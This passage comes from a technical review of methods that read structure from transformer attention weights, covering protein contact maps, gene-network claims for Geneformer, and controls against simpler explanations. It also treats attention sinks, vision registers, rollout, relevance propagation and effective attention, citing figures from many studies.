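Randomly renamed proteins are unlike anything in ESM-2's training data, but Batra and Keluskar conclude that this unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the collapse in overlap. They measured unfamiliarity as the drop in the average log-probability that ESM-2 gives to the letters of the sequence. Larger drops tended to go with lower overlap (rank correlation −0.70). But with random renaming, the log-probability stopped falling after about six amino acids had changed, while the overlap continued to fall from 0.354 to 0.015. With exchanges among similar amino acids, the sequences became steadily less familiar, yet the overlap stayed above 0.65.

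This only partly answers the objection. Once the log-probability stops falling, it no longer shows how unfamiliar a sequence is, so the overlap may still be falling because the sequences are becoming less familiar. Exchanges among similar amino acids are also common in evolution, which makes the resulting proteins closer to the training data in a way that the average log-probability may not capture.

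Another problem with the comparison is that the classical methods are refitted to the renamed alignment, while ESM-2 keeps the parameters it learned from the original letters. Random initialisation treats all amino acids alike, so an ESM-2 trained from scratch on a completely renamed database should give about the same contacts for renamed proteins as the current model gives for the originals. Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that such a model might pass the test.

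The comparison includes MSA Transformer for fairness, because it receives a whole alignment, as the classical methods do. Its overlap of 0.147 is good evidence that it doesn't compute contacts purely from the column statistics in its input. But its parameters also come from training on the original letters. A more informative experiment would train such a model on alignments with the letters renamed differently each time, so that only patterns independent of the letters could help.

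The result doesn't rule out that ESM-2 learned coevolution. A program could store a coevolution model for every protein family and use the letters of the input to look up the right one. Its predicted contacts would come entirely from coevolution, but it would fail the renaming test because a renamed protein wouldn't match any family. Zhang and colleagues describe ESM-2 as working in a similar way, with pairs of motifs instead of whole families, so it should also fail after random renaming. Renaming that only exchanges similar amino acids would do less damage if the model can still recognise the motifs.

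Batra and Keluskar also cite Thorstenson's drop of 30 to 36 points as evidence that amino acid identity carries a signal separate from covariation. The drop can't show this, because a model that relied entirely on coevolution would also find new proteins with few relatives harder. The renaming test better supports a narrower conclusion, that the predictions depend on which amino acids occupy which positions and that high contact precision on natural proteins doesn't reveal this dependence. The dependence doesn't harm a contact readout for natural proteins with many relatives. For designed proteins with unusual sequences, the readout needs testing on similar proteins with known structures before anyone relies on it.

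## Ruling out simpler explanations

To test whether a model has learned the structure read from its attention weights, researchers compare the readout with controls that each isolate one simpler explanation. The table lists six common explanations.

| Simpler explanation | How it can produce a good score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Objects usually follow their verbs closely | Always link to the token at the best fixed distance |
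| Token identity | Names and numbers look the same in both languages | Link equal tokens, and pick the nearest if there are several |
| Co-occurrence | Two genes are active in the same cells | Plain correlation, computed without a model |
| Architecture | Random layers still pass on information about tokens | An untrained copy of the model |
| Fitting of the readout | A regression learns the relation from its labels | A control task with random answers |
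| Hub tokens | A few tokens have most of the links | Random networks in which every token keeps its number of links |

A control should be tuned as carefully as the readout. A fixed-distance baseline should use the distance that works best on the selection data, and an untrained copy of the model should get its own search for the best head. Even a rule that only matches identical words can be a strong baseline, as it was for coreference in BERT.

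A single fixed distance is too crude a control when links become rarer with distance, as contacts in proteins do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter one. It fitted classifiers to predict whether inserting a hidden vector from a written chain of reasoning lets a language model solve a task. Vectors from early in the chain worked more often, so a classifier could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 classifiers beat their shuffled versions, by 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in the other. For proteins, the equivalent control shuffles the contact labels among residue pairs equally far apart in the sequence, then repeats the head selection and scoring.

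Shuffling can't separate position from content when the two coincide. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, studied models that receive each cell as a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active. The genes that contributed most to the predicted cell type came early in the list. This could be because the models favour early positions or because highly active genes are informative.

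### Untrained copies

An untrained copy of a model, with the same architecture but random weights, can still score above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for small groups of vector dimensions that respond to related words. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and untrained copies between 0.60 and 0.68. Chance is 0.5, so the untrained copies reached 36 to 52% of the trained models' margin above chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer), which random layers partly preserve.

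*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a measure that fails this check. The measure tests whether a written description of a feature inside a model predicts which texts contain it. On Pythia language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the scores of trained and randomised models were far closer to each other than to those of a control expected to score at chance. A good score therefore can't show that training produced the features.

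Some of the randomised models in that study kept the trained embeddings, while others had random values throughout. Keeping the embeddings gives a stricter control for an attention readout, because tokens that are similar in the trained model stay similar in the randomised model.

The measure also has to be computable on the untrained copy. The untrained protein models that Vig and colleagues tried had no attention weights above 0.3, so precision over such weights could not be compared with that of the trained models. Ranking all pairs by weight would have allowed a comparison. Beating an untrained copy is still not enough, since the fixed-distance rule also beat the untrained BERT-large on every relation in the earlier table.

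### Control tasks

A readout with fitted parameters can learn the relation from its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task, which has the same form as the real task but random answers that depend only on the word. For dependency links, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned to link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and it keeps that rule in every sentence. A fitted readout can solve this only by memorising each word's rule, so its accuracy shows how much it can learn from labels alone. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

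Hewitt and Liang used random control tasks to test classifiers trained on ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear classifier identified the part of speech of 97.2% of words, and a small neural network identified 97.3%. On the control task, the linear classifier scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. The network's selectivity, the gap between its real and control accuracy, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear classifier. On dependency links, a similar network did better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

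Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because word identities are easier to read from it.

How much this matters for attention depends on the readout. A single head has no fitted parameters, so the only risk is that the chosen head scores well by chance. The regression on BERT's 144 heads has 288 parameters but never receives the words, so it would probably fail a control task based on word identity whatever the heads contain. High selectivity would therefore be little evidence of structure in the heads, and shuffling the labels within each distance would be a harder test. The control task suits classifiers that combine attention weights with word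 vectors.

The random answers also have to be learnable. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a classifier to read DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its hidden vectors. The classifier was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a copy trained on random labels. If each question were given its own random label, no classifier could do better on new questions than guessing, which is right about 25% of the time with four options. Such a control can detect leakage between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much the classifier can learn by itself.

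*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a lookup table is the best solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity ranked its own method last, because the method reached 74.5% on the control task, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. Its explanation is that a model's vectors may already contain what the control task requires. Word identity is an obvious candidate, so a high control score needn't come from the classifier.

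### Gene networks read from attention

The most thorough use of such controls concerns gene regulation. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a gene regulatory network records which factor controls which genes. According to the Geneformer paper, pretraining encoded "network hierarchy in the attention weights" through self-supervision alone. If so, researchers could read regulation directly from the weights.

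Kendiukhov tested this claim in a single-author preprint with 37 analyses, most of them on Geneformer and some on a similar model, scGPT. Both models treat genes as tokens and learned by filling in hidden parts of a cell's profile. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of activity, and scGPT receives each gene with its measured activity.

The main data come from an experiment that silenced 2,024 genes one at a time in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention weights with it and checked whether the genes whose activity changed ranked highest. Only 280 silenced genes had enough measurable effects to score. Kendiukhov took the weights from layer 13 of Geneformer's 18 layers, having chosen that layer beforehand on 497 brain cells, so luck in choosing the layer can't have inflated the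 result. The table gives the AUROC in K562 and in RPE1, a cell line from the retina.

| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.704 (layer 13) | 0.747 (layer 15) |
| Plain correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the affected gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Regression on gene statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to that regression | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

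A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene is silenced, so it can't contain information about pairs. It still predicts the outcome better than any other single score, because genes whose activity varies a lot tend to change after almost any intervention. The K562 figure of 0.881 comes from 151 of the 280 silenced genes, but a later run on 269 of the 280 gave 0.887.

The regression in the last two rows tests whether attention adds anything to statistics that need no model (a gene's average activity, its variance and the share of cells in which the measurement misses it). Kendiukhov fitted the regression to all 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and another gene, and scored it on silenced genes it had not seen. The result stayed the same when the test also held out the affected genes, and when a more flexible model replaced the regression.

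Kendiukhov also compared each affected gene with unaffected genes that had similar statistics. Attention still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.609, but adding it to the gene statistics did not improve the prediction. The matching was probably incomplete. If it had been complete, the gene statistics could not have separated the groups, and adding attention should have helped. With five different matches per affected gene, one gene in six would be affected, but the share was 26.5%, so some unaffected genes must have been matched more than once.

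In RPE1, attention clearly beats correlation when the pool has 2,000 genes, but not when it has about 3,300. On 418 silenced genes that could be scored both ways, attention led by 0.168 with the smaller pool, and correlation led by 0.024 with the larger one. In K562, the preprint's figures are inconsistent. Attention's lead over correlation is 0.001 at layer 13 and 0.040 at layer 15, while a supplementary analysis gives 0.060 with no layer specified. Attention's highest score at any layer is 0.787, so it stays well below variance in all of these comparisons.

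### What gene statistics and hubs explain

The two benchmarks are the silencing experiment and TRRUST, a database of known pairs of transcription factors and their targets. To correct for gene activity, Kendiukhov fitted a model that predicts each of layer 13's attention weights from activity statistics, subtracted the prediction and scored what remained. On TRRUST, the correction lowered attention's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. Attention lost about 76% of its above-chance signal, while correlation lost only about 9%. In RPE1, attention lost about 88%.

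In a supplementary analysis, the correction for expression adjusted for how strongly the two genes' activities correlate, and attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST. This doesn't contradict the result above, because the two analyses corrected for different things. Together, they mean that the match comes mainly from properties of single genes and hardly at all from co-expression. The claim in the preprint's title that attention captures co-expression is therefore misleading, and Kendiukhov restates it in terms of gene-level features in the supplement.

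The correction may also remove real signal. Strong regulation may itself make a gene vary more, in which case subtracting the effect of variance also subtracts some of the signal from regulation. The 0.54 is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of the information attention carries about specific pairs.

Hubs can also explain part of the match. A factor such as GATA1 has many known targets, so a score that is high for every pair involving GATA1 will be right about many of them without distinguishing its targets from other genes. The control rewires the reference network at random. If A regulates x and B regulates y, one swap makes A regulate y and B regulate x, so each gene keeps its number of links. After many swaps, the network keeps only these numbers from the original.

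Layer 13's weights scored 0.66 against the real network and an average of 0.63 against 200 rewired ones. The number of links per gene therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the above-chance signal. The remaining 0.03 is barely significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests).

### Ablations that could not change the score

Switching off Geneformer's "regulatory" heads, the ones that best match TRRUST, lowered the K562 score less than switching off 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov therefore calls the regulatory heads "the most dispensable ones" in a summary of the study, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*.

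Another possible explanation is the order of computation. The baseline for these tests is 0.704, the score of layer 13's attention weights, so the score was probably read from that layer. A transformer computes its layers in order, with attention before the feed-forward part in each layer, so nothing that happens after layer 13's attention can change the weights there.

| Part switched off | Change in AUROC | Before layer 13's attention? |
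|---|---|---|
| All heads of layer 14 | 0.0000 | No |
| Feed-forward part of layer 15 | 0.0000 | No |
| Feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 | No |
| Top 5 or top 10 heads on a combined ranking | 0.0000 | Probably not |
| Feed-forward part of layer 8 | −0.0053 | Yes |
| Top 50 regulatory heads | −0.0021 | Some |
| 10 random heads | −0.0029 | Most |
| 20 random heads | −0.0071 | Most |
| 50 random heads | −0.0002 | Most |

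The first four rows cover five ablations, all of which left the score exactly at the baseline. Kendiukhov's list of statistical tests includes no p-value for any of them, as expected if all 280 differences were zero. The combined ranking multiplies a head's match with TRRUST by its layer's score on the silencing data, which favours late layers. These five results are uninformative because the ablations couldn't have changed the score.

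The results for the regulatory heads are only partly informative. The match with TRRUST peaks at layer 15, so many of these heads probably come after layer 13. Random heads are spread over all layers, and roughly two-thirds of them come earlier. This difference in position alone could make random heads look more important. The result for random heads is also unstable, since 20 heads lowered the score and 50 did not.

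Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model by measuring changes in hidden vectors and in the final output, but the check needed to measure the change in layer 13's attention weights. The largest change in hidden vectors came from switching off the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15, which had no effect on the score. Late heads are also closer to the output, which may be why disturbing the regulatory heads changed the output so much more than disturbing random ones. These ablations are therefore much weaker evidence against a use claim than they appear from the unchanged score of 0.704.

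A fairer comparison takes the random heads from the same layers as the regulatory heads. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models*, a 2025 preprint on scGPT and two DNA models, found that heads strongly associated with biological features mattered more for task performance than uninformative heads in the same layers. The tasks differ from Kendiukhov's, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

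### Effects of silencing and direct regulation

Predicting which genes change when one is silenced is a different task from identifying direct regulation. If gene A controls B and B controls C, silencing A changes both B and C, but only B is a direct target of A. Only 14 of the 280 genes silenced in K562 encode transcription factors, so most of the test is barely relevant to the links in a regulatory network.

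The regression could therefore easily miss information about direct targets in the attention weights. Suppose each of the 14 factors had 20 direct targets among the genes tested. Those 280 pairs would be 1.8% of the roughly 15,700 affected pairs in the data. Even if adding attention moved all 280 to the top of the ranking, the AUROC would rise from 0.895 by only about 0.002, and an imperfect signal would raise it by less. So the unchanged AUROC shows that attention doesn't help to predict the effects of silencing, but it is only weak evidence about whether attention reflects direct regulation.

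Scores against TRRUST are a better test of direct regulation, but only 175 known pairs fall within the 2,000 genes tested in K562. In another analysis, 13 of 18 transcription factors had a single known target among the genes, so the AUROC for each of those 13 depended on the rank of one gene. In RPE1, the mean AUROC across 54 factors was 0.559 for attention, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and 0.540 for correlation. On brain cells, attention, correlation and two programs built for inferring gene networks all scored between 0.52 and 0.53. Kendiukhov suggests that every method may be limited there because the database was compiled from other tissues, in which case the scores can't show which method is better.

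A better readout might find more than the raw weights contain. Kendiukhov tried one that compares the output each gene receives from attention, including the value vectors. Its best layer reached only 0.587 on the silencing data, below plain correlation. The model may never have learned regulation, or it may store it in a form that these readouts don't detect.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, a case where regulation is known to be present and the tests find it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built a setting that could provide one. They simulated cells with 128 genes and known regulatory links, trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million of these cells, then added a prediction module and trained the model further on the effects of changing each gene. For comparison, they used models with random weights throughout and models with a trained scGPT but an untrained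 prediction module. Their method traces a prediction back to the input genes and doesn't read attention weights. They found that the conclusions depended strongly on the choice of reference, baseline and null model.

Knowing the true network in a simulation doesn't guarantee that the model has learned it. The trained model predicted the main directions of change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, but its average error across all genes was larger than that of a baseline that always predicts the average response (0.855 against 0.606). If a readout misses a link in this simulation, the readout may have failed to detect it, or the model may not have learned it.

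## Why a large attention weight can mean little

A readout can beat fixed distances, untrained copies of the model and shuffled labels and still contain large weights on tokens that contribute almost nothing to the model's calculations. This happens for several reasons, most of which are easy to check for.

### Short value vectors

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight, then adds up the results. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 2. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the second token contributes more than twice as much despite having a ninth of the weight.

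Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured what token j contributes to token i as

contribution = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, with f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer. Wⱽ and bⱽ turn that vector into a value vector, and Wᴼ maps the head's output back to the width of the model's token vectors. Wᴼ belongs in the measure because it can also stretch or shrink a vector. The model computes all these numbers anyway, so the measure needs no extra runs.

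In BERT-base, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the length of f(x) had a standard deviation of 22% of its mean in the average head. In the most variable head, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66, so two words with equal weights could make contributions that differed thirteenfold in size. Common words tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, but only 0.06 between rarity and weight. A weight of 0.3 on "the" therefore usually contributes less than a weight of 0.3 on a rare noun.

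The measure also improved word alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German–English translation model five times. They linked each target word to the source word with either the largest attention weight or the largest contribution. The table gives the average alignment error rate in percent. Each row of weights can be assigned to either the word the decoder predicts or the word it has just read.

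| Row assigned to | Layers | Weights | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted word | Average over layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Predicted word | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word just read | Average over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Using contributions instead of attention weights lowered the error rate by 5 to 8 points. Assigning rows to the word just read lowered it by 18 points in the best layer, so using contributions does not remove the need to choose the right row. The best error rate was between those of the word aligners fast-align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0).

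Contributions can also help to choose a layer without labels, but the method is unreliable. With rows assigned to the word just read, the layer with the largest average contribution was the best layer, but with rows assigned to the predicted word, the same rule chose a layer with an error rate of 83.0. Choosing a single head this way gave error rates of 23.6 to 25.7 in four of the five models and 77.5 in the fifth.

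This problem shows up as a negative correlation between a head's weights and the lengths of its value vectors. Replacing weights with contributions throughout the readout fixes it, but requires retuning any threshold because the rows no longer sum to 1. The measure still ignores direction, so two long contributions can each look important even when they point in opposite directions and cancel.

### Attention sinks in text models

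An attention sink is a token that receives large weights from most other tokens but contributes little information to the heads' output. In BERT, the separator between two passages is a sink. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the rank correlation between an attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words, so larger weights on separators tended to fall on shorter vectors. Clark and colleagues had suggested that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing relevant to collect, and the short vectors support this.

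In next-token models the sink is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys were much shorter than those of other tokens but pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so this alignment made the dot product large despite the short keys. The first token's value vectors were also short, so its large weight added little to the output.

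Researchers still debate why models develop sinks. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural sink because it cannot attend to any other token, so attention never changes its content, while every later token can attend to it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain why a model needs a sink. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a deep model can mix too much. Attending to a token with little content limits the mixing. In their experiments, the strength of the sink depended on context length, depth and how training texts were packed together.

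*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two studies that disagree about what a sink does. One treats it as a null position for heads with no relevant token to attend to, and the other as a place where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites work in which the sink carries structured, global information that affects the output. A readout can discard the sink without losing anything if it is a null position, but if it stores information, some of that may come from the token the readout is meant to find. In a next-token model, the first token can't store information from the rest of the input, because it can't attend to later tokens. Sinks later in the sequence could, and so could sinks in models that attend in both directions.

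Gated attention lets a head output nothing, and according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* this removes the reason to hold a sink. This fits the null-position explanation better. A common version of that explanation blames the softmax, which forces every row to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, but the softmax may not be the whole cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports first-token sinks that grow stronger with depth in Mamba, a type of sequence model without softmax attention. However, the study reconstructs its weights from the model's internal calculations, so they may not be fully comparable to softmax attention weights.

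A sink shows up as a column with large weights in nearly every row, even for unrelated inputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. These sinks move and often fall on mask tokens or white space, so checking only the first column can miss them.

The remedy is to delete the sink's column from the attention matrix, as with other special tokens, or to use contributions instead of weights. Removing the token from the input harms the model's predictions. When Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, dropped the first few tokens from a model's memory during long texts, its prediction error rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens brought the error back down.

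### Background patches in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. An extra class token collects information about the whole image, and its weights on the patches form an attention map. The maps of DINO, a model trained without labels, follow the outlines of objects, which made them popular for finding objects automatically. The maps of its successor, DINOv2, contain isolated patches with very large weights, often in empty background areas.

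In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these artifacts to unusually long output vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most output vectors had lengths below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They fell on patches that looked like their neighbours, so overwriting them lost little information.

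The outliers stored information about the whole image. A simple classifier given one outlier token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. An outlier's position in the image was harder to recover than an ordinary patch's (22.8% accuracy against 41.7%). A large weight on an outlier therefore reveals little about that part of the picture. Weighting attention by vector length may not remove the outliers, because they hold useful information, unlike separators in BERT. That correction might work in another model, OpenCLIP, where the artifacts appeared in the keys and queries but not in the values.

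To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained the models with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. One register removed the visible artifacts, and the group used four. The table shows the percentage of images in which an algorithm that locates objects without labels found an object correctly, with and without registers.

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
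|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III (trained with labels) | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP (trained with captions) | 38.8 | 37.1 |

The original DINO scored 61.9 without registers, so registers did not fully close the gap. These scores are only indirect evidence about attention weights, because the algorithm used the key vectors of DINOv2 and the value vectors of the other two models. The evidence that registers clean the weights themselves comes from plotted attention maps.

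In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier work and confirmed that registers clean DINOv2's attention maps. They also found that small models can have outliers, and that checking vector lengths alone can miss some outliers. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, a patch could dominate the attention map without having an unusually long vector. They concluded that the cause of the outliers is still unknown.

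Retraining an existing model to add registers is rarely practical. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows how to imitate registers without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers.

### Positions that mix several tokens

Attention weights connect positions, but people read them as connections between the tokens that started there. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how strongly the vector at each position in BERT depends on each input token. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

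Even so, a fitted linear map correctly identified the original token for 93% of the last layer's vectors. This may be why single heads deep in a network can still give good links, as the best contact heads in protein models do. A late head's link to "ate" usually does lead to that word's position, but the head may be collecting the context stored there.

Attention rollout traces late weights back to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer into one table W and compute

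A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to its input. Rollout is the product of these matrices over all layers, R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁.

Suppose token b attends only to a in layer 1, while c attends only to itself. In layer 2, c attends only to b. The layer 2 weights show no connection between c and a. In the rollout, half of c's row comes from b's layer 1 row, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and half from c's own layer 1 row, (0, 0, 1), which gives 0.25 on a, 0.25 on b and 0.5 on c. Attention flow, a second method from the same paper, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token.

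Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an unknown token and measured the change in the prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention, averaged across 2,000 sentences.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
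|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow both do far better than the raw weights of the last layer. But the raw weights of the first layer, where each position still represents its own token, score almost as high as the best rollout. No method worked well on a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a larger model. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

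### Where rollout fails

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and feed-forward parts of each layer, and assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout calculation passes on, not for what happens to the model's token vectors.

Sinks make rollout worse, because each multiplication moves more weight onto them. Liang and colleagues found that the rollouts of different texts looked alike, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. They split the product by the number of attention steps. Information can pass through attention or bypass it in each layer, so a model with 28 layers has 2²⁸ paths. The average path has 14 attention steps, and paths with three or fewer receive about 0.001% of the total weight. Sinks affect these short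 paths least, so rollout gives almost no weight to its most informative part.

Liang and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on maps from other models to recognise which text had produced a map, then applying it to Qwen2-1.5B. It was right 27.9% of the time with rollout and 76.5% with the part with exactly three attention steps. This shows that the short paths keep more information about the text, but not that their links match an annotation any better.

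Rollout has a further problem in next-token models, where earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. This makes it favour the beginning of the input, so Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout in such a model and compared the words it ranked most important with the annotated answers in SQuAD, a reading test. Mean average precision was 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. On images, rollout scored 43.6 and *AtMan*'s method 65.5, and rollout concentrated weight on the last two patches. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, which was designed for models whose tokens can also attend to later ones.

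### Relevance propagation against token removal

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) includes the parts that rollout omits. It starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions that treat attention differently. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and passes the whole share through the value vectors. AttnLRP passes half to the values and half through the weights and the softmax to the queries and keys.

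The group fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and long film reviews (IMDB). They removed one token at a time and correlated the change in output with each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting from the least important and once from the most important, and compared the damage between the two orders, where a larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
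|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Removing single tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout's correlation of 0.08 is far below the 0.71 it reached on verb number, where a single word usually decides the answer. CP-LRP does best on short sentences, but its advantage in correlation disappears on long reviews. The group found that ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers.

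The last row shows that removing single tokens is an imperfect measure of their importance. On IMDB, it ranks tokens less well than both versions of relevance propagation when many tokens are removed together. A likely reason is that long reviews repeat themselves, so deleting one of five negative words changes little. A low correlation with single-token removal is therefore weaker evidence against a method on long texts than on short ones.

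AttnLRP also has a mathematical flaw, because its scores can change with the order of multiplication even when the function stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the equal split gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24, so all three are equally important. In two versions of a small network that differed only in this order, the correlation between AttnLRP's scores was 0.79 instead of 1.

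All the tests used BERT or small networks. Deleting tokens also creates inputs unlike the training data. These methods estimate how much each token matters for one prediction, and the results give no reason to expect better word alignments or protein contacts from them than from a well-chosen head.

### Different weights, same output

An attention head can produce the same output with different weights. Suppose three tokens have the single-number values 2, 1 and 0. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 1, and so do the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The second token goes from the smallest weight to the largest, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

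Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output whenever the number of tokens is more than one greater than the length of the value vectors, which is 64 in BERT. The head's output is AT, where A is the matrix of attention weights and the rows of T are the transformed value vectors. If T has more rows than independent columns, some non-zero row vectors ã satisfy ãT = 0, and adding a multiple of ã to a row of A leaves the output unchanged. With 128 tokens, at least 63 independent choices of ã also keep the row's sum at 1. The new weights stay positive if the multiple is small enough, because softmax never produces exact zeros.

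Their remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, both sets of weights have the effective attention (0.4, 0.2, 0). The third token gets 0 because its value is zero. Effective attention weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative. In BERT, effective attention removed the peaks on separators in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) confirmed this for separators and punctuation but found that the start marker kept its weight. Neither paper measured whether effective attention matches annotated relations better than raw attention does.

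*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that alternative weights should count only if the head could produce them from its queries and keys, a test that many of the alternatives in the proof may fail. The objection is sound. Even without it, the existence of other weights that give the same output matters less for extraction than for explanation. A trained model computes exactly one set of weights for each input, so a score against an annotation is reproducible whether or not such alternatives exist. But if they do exist, we can't infer that the output would have changed if the weights had been different.

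BERT's raw and effective attention are normally identical for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and they diverge more as inputs get longer than that. Raw attention is therefore mostly safe to interpret for single sentences, but not for paragraphs.

### One relation in several heads, several relations in one head

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so a token can also have a large average weight even though its contributions cancel. If two heads put a weight of 0.8 on a token but their contributions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average weight is 0.8 and the total contribution is zero. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add a token's contributions over all heads before measuring the length of the sum, ‖Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)‖. The alignment results for whole layers use this version.

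When several heads each capture part of a relation, the best single head scores only moderately, and adding others raises the score. The simplest remedy is to average a few selected heads, which helped with both grammatical relations and protein contacts.

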